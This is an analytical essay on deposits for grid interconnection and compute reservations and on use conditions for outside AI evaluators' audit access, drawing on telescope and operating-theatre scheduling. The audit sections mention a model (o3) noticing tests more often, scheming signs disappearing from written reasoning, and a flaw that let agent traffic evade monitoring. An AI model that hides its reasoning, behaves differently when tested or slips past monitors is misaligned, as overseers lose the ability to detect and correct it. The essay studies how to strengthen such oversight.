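American developers can request power for one data centre from several utilities and build wherever they get it first. Each utility then plans for a customer that may go elsewhere, and the combined requests overstate future demand.

Texas passed a law in June 2025 on connecting large electricity users to the grid. For sites above 75 MW, the main requirements are rights to the site, a study fee of at least $100,000, financial security for each MW, and disclosure of any "substantially similar" request elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The state's regulator proposed security of $50,000 per MW, and a customer that withdrew would lose 80% of it, according to the National Law Review. The power company NRG (2025) suggested $10,000 per MW, fully refundable. BTW Media reported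 in July 2026 that the final rule was due by December.

Under the Texas Legislature's bill, a utility that accepts a qualifying payment must generally preserve the customer's contracted capacity, so the deposit in effect buys a firm reservation.

Texas has also begun to study large users in groups. The first group's transmission plan is due in autumn 2027, according to Utility Dive, so there are no outcomes yet.

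Federal rules are less settled. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to standardise connections for users of 20 MW or more, with deposits and withdrawal penalties like those in Order 2023, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users. It asked PJM, one of the six, to explain why PJM had no non-refundable application fee or increasingly strict readiness tests to deter duplicate requests, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*.

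PJM planned to sometimes cut power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

### How large a deposit has to be

Let p be the chance that an applicant's project succeeds and V what success is worth to the applicant. Let F be a fee that the applicant never gets back, and D a deposit that it loses only if the project fails. The applicant's expected gain is:

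p × V − F − (1 − p) × D

It applies if this is above zero, which means that:

p × V > F + (1 − p) × D

The deposit at which it just breaks even is therefore:

D = (p × V − F) / (1 − p)

If a speculator has a 10% chance of success, a success is worth $5 million, and the fee is $0.1 million, the break-even deposit is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or about $0.44 million. The table shows how quickly this deposit rises with the chance of success when the value and fee stay the same.

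| Chance of success | Break-even deposit |
|---|---|
| 5% | $0.16 million |
| 10% | $0.44 million |
| 30% | $2.0 million |
| 50% | $4.8 million |
| 80% | $19.5 million |

An operator that asked for $0.5 million would deter the applicant with a 10% chance of success but not the one with an 80% chance. It wouldn't need to know either applicant's chance, because applicants use their own estimates in deciding whether to apply.

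A deposit is also much cheaper for serious applicants than a plain fee. The operator would have to charge everyone $0.5 million to deter the same speculator with a fee alone. With a $0.5 million deposit and the $0.1 million fee, the applicant with an 80% chance expects to lose $0.2 million in total.

The formula suggests that a deposit at the bottom of Ofgem's range would deter speculators who are unlikely to succeed. For a 100 MW project, a speculator with a 10% chance would risk £23.75 million and, ignoring fees, would apply only if success was worth more than £214 million. In Ofgem's model, an entire 100 MW data centre that connects in 2029 is worth £210 million after costs, and someone who sells only the site and its connection should get much less. In Texas, the same speculator would lose $4 million on withdrawal and would apply if success was worth more than $36 million. This may be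 why Ofgem doesn't want to simply copy foreign deposits. It understands that Spain's deposit of €40,000 per MW has had little effect on the queue there.

Deterring duplicate requests takes a larger deposit than deterring single long-shot requests. Suppose a developer wants one data centre, worth $5 million to it, and each utility it asks has an independent 30% chance of offering power in time. If the developer pays only a $0.1 million fee per request, an eighth request is still worth making. Adding a $0.44 million deposit, which it loses on every site it doesn't build, would limit it to four requests. The deposit would have to exceed $1.2 million to make even a second request unprofitable. Mandatory disclosure, as in Texas, could be a cheaper way to find duplicates if utilities can check what developers tell them.

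### Getting people to leave

A deposit that keeps weak projects out of the queue also gives projects already in it a reason to stay, because a developer that withdraws loses the whole deposit but has a chance of recovering it by waiting.

A partial refund for early exit fixes this. Suppose the developer with the $0.44 million deposit learns that its chance has fallen from 10% to 2%. If it stays, it has a 2% chance of $5 million, worth $0.1 million, and a 98% chance of losing the deposit. It would do better to leave now if it could get back a little over a quarter of the deposit.

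Ofgem considered this problem when it compared three designs, scoring each out of five on four criteria.

| Design | Deters weak projects | Encourages exit | Encourages progress | Simple to run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sum at entry, returned on connection | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Whole sum at entry, returned in stages | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Sum that rises over time | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

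Ofgem prefers requiring the whole deposit at entry, although more respondents to its earlier consultation supported each of the other two designs. All three designs score 11 when the marks for simplicity are excluded, so the case for Ofgem's preference depends on how much an operator wants to avoid paperwork. Developers already in the queue could leave before the new deposit took effect without paying it, and this one-off chance may remove more projects from the queue than the deposit does later.

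### Small but serious applicants

The formula assumes that anyone who would gain from applying can find the money. Suppose a small company has an 80% chance of success, worth $5 million. With a deposit of $500,000, its expected gain is $3.8 million. But if it has only $200,000 and no bank will lend it the rest, it can't apply. A rich speculator with a 15% chance of success can pay the deposit and expects to gain $0.2 million. A deposit that screens out applicants with poor prospects therefore also excludes those who can't raise the money, even if their prospects are good.

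A flat deposit also deters small projects whose developers do have the cash. A developer with an 80% chance of a success worth only $200,000 expects to gain $160,000, which is less than the $200,000 it expects to lose in fee and deposit. Order 2023 has a mild form of this problem. Under the scale in Orrick (2024), the study deposit is $60,000 for a 25 MW plant ($2,400 per MW) and $250,000 for a 500 MW plant ($500 per MW).

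A deposit costs its owner more the longer the wait, because the money would earn more elsewhere. Ofgem modelled this cost for a 100 MW data centre that is certain to go ahead and pays the deposit in cash.

| Year of connection | Value with no deposit | With 2.5% deposit | With 7.5% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £210 million | £205 million | £192 million |
| 2032 | £163 million | £153 million | £131 million |
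| 2035 | £127 million | £113 million | £84 million |

Ofgem concludes that its proposed range of deposits wouldn't materially affect viable projects, since their annual rate of return would fall by at most 1.7 percentage points. But the largest deposit removes a third of the value of a project that connects in 2035, and the developer may have no control over that date. techUK, which represents technology companies, supports a deposit in principle but calls the proposed level "extremely high". *Pay To Stay* (Mondaq, 2026), written by lawyers, predicts an "outright cull". Ofgem replies, reasonably, that viable projects may gain if others leave the queue and allow them to connect sooner.

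Several remedies would help small applicants without letting speculators back in. Operators can set deposits per unit of capacity and exempt small requests. Ofgem's 40 MW threshold exempts projects that together make up only about 1% of the data centre capacity in the queue, though developers may respond by proposing many 39 MW projects. Ofgem would also accept a bank's letter of credit or another company's guarantee instead of cash. This helps an applicant with a sponsor, such as a university or a foundation, but banks may refuse a letter of credit to a small firm they consider risky. If teams receive play-money budgets, the deposit could be in those credits, so that a team's wealth outside the cluster wouldn't matter.

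The main alternative to requiring money is requiring proof that a project is ready. This adds little work for serious applicants because their projects need much of that work anyway, but someone has to check the proof, and applicants may do only the minimum, as satellite operators did with their launch milestones. Some requirements are also circular. A customer may not sign a contract for a data centre that has no power, but the developer needs that contract to keep its claim to the power.

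### What carries over to a cluster

Computing centres could manage with smaller deposits than grid operators, because a cancelled reservation doesn't force them to redesign a power line, and another team can soon use the GPUs. A team that cancelled early enough could get its whole deposit back.

It is hard to decide when a team should get its deposit back. A data centre developer gets its deposit back on connection, which is hard to fake when building costs £9.5 million per MW. If a team with 400 reserved GPUs only had to use them, it could start a pointless job on the first morning to recover its deposit. Teams that never turned up would lose their deposits, but the operator would still have to check the rest for sham use.

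A trial run is probably a better entrance test for large requests, and it would resemble the small first award that UKRI has expected of some applicants. A team that wanted 400 GPUs for a month could first run its program on eight of them for a day, using 192 of the 288,000 GPU-hours requested. The team would need working code and data to pass, but no money. The test can't show that the team will need all 400 GPUs, so the operator could release them in stages as the work grew.

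## Would use conditions work for audit access?

A one-day trial run can show that a team's code works. There is no equally simple test of whether an outside evaluator is making good use of a place inside an AI company, because the evaluator is looking for problems that may not exist.

An evaluator may hold a place for audit access and do little with it while others wait. A use-it-or-lose-it rule could help in that case. But if the developer grants access that is too short, too limited or too late to be useful, the evaluator would lose its place under the same rule because of something the developer did.

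### Idle evaluators and unusable access

No evaluator seems to have been documented leaving a place idle while another waited for it. It may still happen, because neither evaluators nor companies normally publish how much of the access was used. But evaluators have little reason to hoard places they have to staff, and overcommitment is a more likely problem. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) expect some evaluators to move staff from pre-release testing to work inside companies. An organisation that accepted several places at once could leave some of them thinly staffed.

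There is much more evidence of unusable access. The European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outsiders had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the January paper by Charnock and colleagues, such short windows also make extra information about the model less useful, because evaluators don't have time to read and use it.

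Other access was too limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Von Arx also says that only two of the four assessors in OpenAI's November programme seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships,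 and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

Access can also come too late. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues in the Axios article that a misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. Some evidence may also have disappeared by then. While OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming can likewise grow during training and then vanish from view, as the model learns to leave them out of its written reasoning. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss those signs.

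Most of these complaints come from evaluators and critics who want more access. Short or narrow access can still be productive. One METR employee, for example, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Three weeks with the right access was enough in this case, so a rule that only counted days would leave out much of what makes access usable.

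### What would count as use

A use condition needs a measure, and the obvious candidates all have problems.

| Measure of use | How an evaluator could game it | How it could distort the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hours logged | Send junior staff to fill the desks | Penalises analysis done elsewhere |
| Tests run | Repeat cheap automated tests | Discourages interviews and reading code |
| Report delivered | Submit a thin report on time | Rewards dropping open questions |
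| Findings published | Present minor flaws as serious | Lets the developer's redactions lower the count |

Measuring use by the number of tests run would also favour rich evaluators. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one hacking benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. An evaluator that can't afford them would run fewer tests and so appear to use its access less.

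A delivered report is a better measure, since outsiders can at least read it. But Charnock and colleagues worry that even an ordinary end date may discourage evaluators from pursuing an unexpected lead. The threat of losing their place would add to that pressure.

Measuring use by published findings could do the most harm, especially if the contract has an exit clause that lets the developer block publication. The developer could suppress a report and then end the evaluator's access for publishing nothing.

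It would also penalise evaluators who looked carefully and found nothing. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw in any quarter, and a good evaluator finds such a flaw 60% of the time. The chance of a serious finding is then 6% a quarter, and the chance of a year without one is 0.94⁴, or 78%. A rule that removed evaluators after a year without findings would therefore remove about four-fifths of the good ones, while keeping any evaluator willing to exaggerate.

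An allocator could instead ask how much a clean result rules out. If a model misbehaves in a share p of test runs, the chance that n independent runs all come out clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of getting 300 clean runs falls below 5% once p is above about 1%, so an evaluator who gets them can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. Ten clean runs only rule out rates above about 26%. Other evaluators could judge from the published method and number of runs how much evidence a clean result provides. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and Apollo's experiments with o3 are a reason to doubt that.

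### When the developer keeps the count

A use condition would give a developer a respectable reason to remove an evaluator it disliked, because the developer usually controls both the access and the records of its use. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A comment on the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* mentions people at evaluation organisations who worry about losing access if they speak out. This evidence is weak and second-hand, but it matches what Lawrence Chan told Axios about staying on companies' good side.

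An evaluator could lose its place without the developer falsifying anything. For example, an evaluator might have a 20-day window and a rule that requires it to use its access on 75% of the days. Its accounts start working on day 6, and the tests need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which arrives on day 11. The evaluator then works nine of the remaining ten days. It loses its place because it used its access on only 45% of the days in the window, although it worked on 90% of the days when it could run the tests.

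So a fair measure would count only the days when the access was usable. Someone other than the developer would have to keep that count, as with the compute promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Legal requirements don't necessarily remove the conflict. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, but the developer still does the hiring. An auditor who expects to be replaced after a harsh report has much the same reason to be cautious as an evaluator without legal backing.

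### How telescopes share out observing time

Astronomers also compete for short periods on telescopes they don't own, and observatories have ways to keep those telescopes busy without judging anyone by results. For its fourth year of observations, the James Webb Space Telescope received 2,377 proposals asking for about 78,000 hours, roughly nine times what was available. Panels of astronomers rank the proposals by scientific merit without seeing the applicants' names, a practice that began with the Hubble telescope in 2018. An astronomer who observes a star and finds no planet keeps the time already awarded, because the panel judged the question worth asking.

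Observatories fill gaps with flexible queues. At the European Southern Observatory, staff carry out many observations on astronomers' behalf and choose each night's work to suit the weather. They sort accepted programmes into three ranks. If bad weather prevents a top-ranked programme from finishing, the observatory can carry it over to a later period. It attempts second-ranked programmes but doesn't promise to carry them over. It uses third-ranked programmes when conditions don't suit the others, so that the telescope doesn't stand idle.

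Some events can't wait for the next round of proposals. The directors of Hubble and Webb can each award up to 10% of observing time at their discretion, including to observe sudden events. Astronomers can also get approval in advance to interrupt the schedule if, for example, a star of a certain kind explodes.

Finally, observatories limit how long observers can keep their data private. On Webb, the usual limit is 12 months, after which anyone can use the data, and large programmes often get no private period. An astronomer who does nothing with the data wastes the head start but can't keep others from using the data once the period ends. This is a kind of use-it-or-lose-it rule that doesn't require anyone to measure use.

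An AI developer that hands out audit places chooses who examines its own systems, and it has a stake in the result. An observatory's director allocates time for studying stars, so the director is a poor model for that developer. The observatory is closer to a third party that allocates evaluators' access to developers' systems.

### What surgeons' blocks show about thresholds

Operating theatres are a closer match for the staffing problem, since each session occupies a room and a team of specialists. Hospitals commonly give a surgeon or department a regular block of time, such as every Tuesday from eight to four. If part of a block is still unbooked some days beforehand, the hospital releases it to others. Many hospitals also review how much of each block is used and may cut those where use falls below a threshold, often 75% to 80%.

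Whether a surgeon near the threshold passes can depend on how utilisation is defined. Suppose a surgeon performs three operations of 1.75 hours each in an eight-hour block, with half an hour of cleaning between operations. Raw utilisation counts only the operations, which take 5.25 hours, or 66% of the block. Adjusted utilisation also counts the cleaning and comes to 78%. If the threshold is 75%, the surgeon fails on raw utilisation but passes on adjusted utilisation.

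Chance is a bigger problem. In a 2003 paper in *Anesthesiology*, Franklin Dexter, an anaesthesiologist who studies theatre scheduling, and colleagues including Alex Macario simulated surgeons with few cases. If a surgeon's measured adjusted utilisation over three months was 65%, the true long-run average could be anywhere from 38% to 83%, at 95% confidence. Even a year of records was not enough to identify surgeons whose use was persistently low. They recommended not basing blocks for surgeons with few cases on utilisation alone. An evaluator with four testing windows a year leaves even fewer records than most surgeons, so an allocator who used a utilisation threshold would often remove the wrong evaluator.

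Dexter and other researchers prefer to size blocks by weighing the cost of idle time against the cost of running over. Suppose an extra hour in the block costs u if it goes unused and saves o if the work would otherwise have run over. It is worth adding hours until the chance that the work fits in the block reaches:

o / (u + o)

If a day of overrun is twice as bad as an idle day, the block should be long enough to finish the review two-thirds of the time. In an audit, running out of time could be far worse than a few idle days, because the evaluator may miss a danger before release. The table shows what this would mean for a review that is equally likely to take any length between 10 and 30 working days.

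| Cost of a missing day, compared with an idle one | Best length of window | Average use of the window |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 days | 88% |
| Twice as much | 23.3 days | 81% |
| Ten times as much | 28.2 days | 71% |

If being a day short is ten times as harmful as having a day idle, an evaluator who booked a window of the right length would, on average, use less than 75% of it. A 75% use threshold would therefore give evaluators good reason to book too little time or stretch out the work. The case for leaving slack on a cluster rests on the same reasoning.

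Dexter and Macario also studied release dates in a 2004 paper in *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, using 754 days of schedules from each of two surgical suites. They compared deciding which service's time to release five days before surgery with deciding the day before. Waiting reduced overruns by less than 15 minutes per room per day. Giving each service the right amount of time initially mattered more. The release date may matter more for audits than for surgery, because an AI company can't admit a new evaluator as quickly as a hospital can move an operation forward.

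### Designs for booking audit places

Nobody seems to have proposed a full booking system for audit places. Charnock and colleagues propose some parts of one, and the rest of the table is inferred from booking rules for telescopes and theatres.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Access rights agreed in advance, with reasons for any refusal | Proposed by Charnock and colleagues |
| A testing window that starts only when the access works | Inference |
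| A release date for places the evaluator can't staff | Inference, from theatres |
| Targeted reviews after serious incidents | Proposed by Charnock and colleagues |
| Time held in reserve for those reviews | Inference, from telescopes |
| An allocator independent of the developer | Inference, from telescopes and grades of auditor independence |

The first duty would fall on the developer. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. A booking rule could also start the window only once the accounts, model and tools all work, and require the developer to give back any days lost after that. In the earlier example, the evaluator would then get its full 20 days, starting on day 11. A developer in a hurry to release the model would have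 a reason to set up access on time if it had also agreed to wait until the window ended.

Evaluators also need to be able to report when access is unusable. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Each of Apollo's two planned reports will include questions that it could not assess. If every evaluator published what access it requested, when it received that access and what the developer refused, outsiders could compare developers, which nobody can do reliably now.

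For evaluators, a release date seems better than forfeiture. An evaluator would confirm its staff and test plan by, say, two weeks before its access window, or give up that window but keep its claim to the next one. This works only if another evaluator is ready to step in, so the developer would have to vet a few reserves in advance. So few organisations are qualified that there may be no reserves, in which case taking the window away would achieve nothing.

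Use conditions are easier to apply to shared model connections, because this part of audit access is really just compute, which can be lent and quickly recalled. Three evaluators who share a connection that allows 1 million tokens a minute might each have a fixed cap of about 333,000. If one of them is writing up results, the developer's software could split that evaluator's share between the other two, giving them 500,000 each. It could take the share back as soon as the first evaluator started testing again. All three already have permission to use the model, so lending the capacity requires no new vetting.

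A reserve for incidents would need both evaluators' time and a developer ready to receive them. If a developer hosted six evaluators for 220 working days a year, reserving a tenth of their time would set aside 132 of 1,320 person-days. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked up to 18 person-days on site, so the reserve would cover about seven investigations of that size. Those three had too little time for the material, so fewer but longer investigations might be better. Evaluators who already work inside the company could do routine work on reserve days until an incident occurred.

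The reserve also depends on someone noticing the incident. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on triggers in advance, such as a failed safety control or a large jump in ability. But many triggers are visible only inside the company, so the developer would still have to report them honestly.

An independent allocator would do the most to separate access from the developer's approval. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team in the same chain of command and then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest is an auditor that another party appoints and pays, and that can enforce its access rights. METR falls short of the highest grade because its access still depends on agreements with each company, even though Anthropic can't veto its reports.

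Developers could pay into a common fund, and a panel could rank evaluators' proposals as astronomers do. A developer might keep a limited right to object to particular people on security grounds. There is a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where a country must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to it. Hiding applicants' names would be harder than in astronomy, because the field is small and the developer has to vet anyone it gives access to. Finding neutral panellists could also be hard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold shares in AI companies, and recommends public registers of such interests and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

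The panel could also limit how long findings stay private. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the private period should end on a fixed date, as it does for telescope data, even if the developer hasn't finished. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, so a delay of more than three months would hold back one report until after the next was due.

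### Security and cost

Every rule that moves places between evaluators increases the number of outsiders who have seen a developer's secrets. If one team of six replaces another during the year, that number rises from six to twelve. This is a strong argument against frequent forfeiture and a somewhat weaker one against releasing a single window to an evaluator the developer has already vetted.

Some turnover may be worthwhile anyway. Charnock and colleagues discuss rotating evaluators between reviews because people who work with a company for years may become too friendly with it. Rotation is based on how long someone has been there, which is much easier to measure than how useful they have been. However, each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Charnock and colleagues also argue that evaluators who have to wait before joining a rival could be less of a security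 risk than employees, who may be free to move at once.

A permanent liaison and standard contracts would reduce the work of hosting evaluators, but a reserve would still cost the developer money even in a year without incidents. The burden is probably heavier for evaluators, relative to their size, because they have fewer staff. An independent allocator would add costs and delays. A five-week application round like the one for Britain's supercomputers would be too slow for an evaluator who needs access to a model within days. The allocator could avoid this delay by approving evaluators once a year and assigning access windows later.

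Other industries accept that on-site inspectors will sometimes be idle. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the federal bank regulator keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues think AI companies already change fast enough to justify continuous assessment. If they are right, a quiet month is no reason to withdraw evaluators' access, because they need to be there when something changes.
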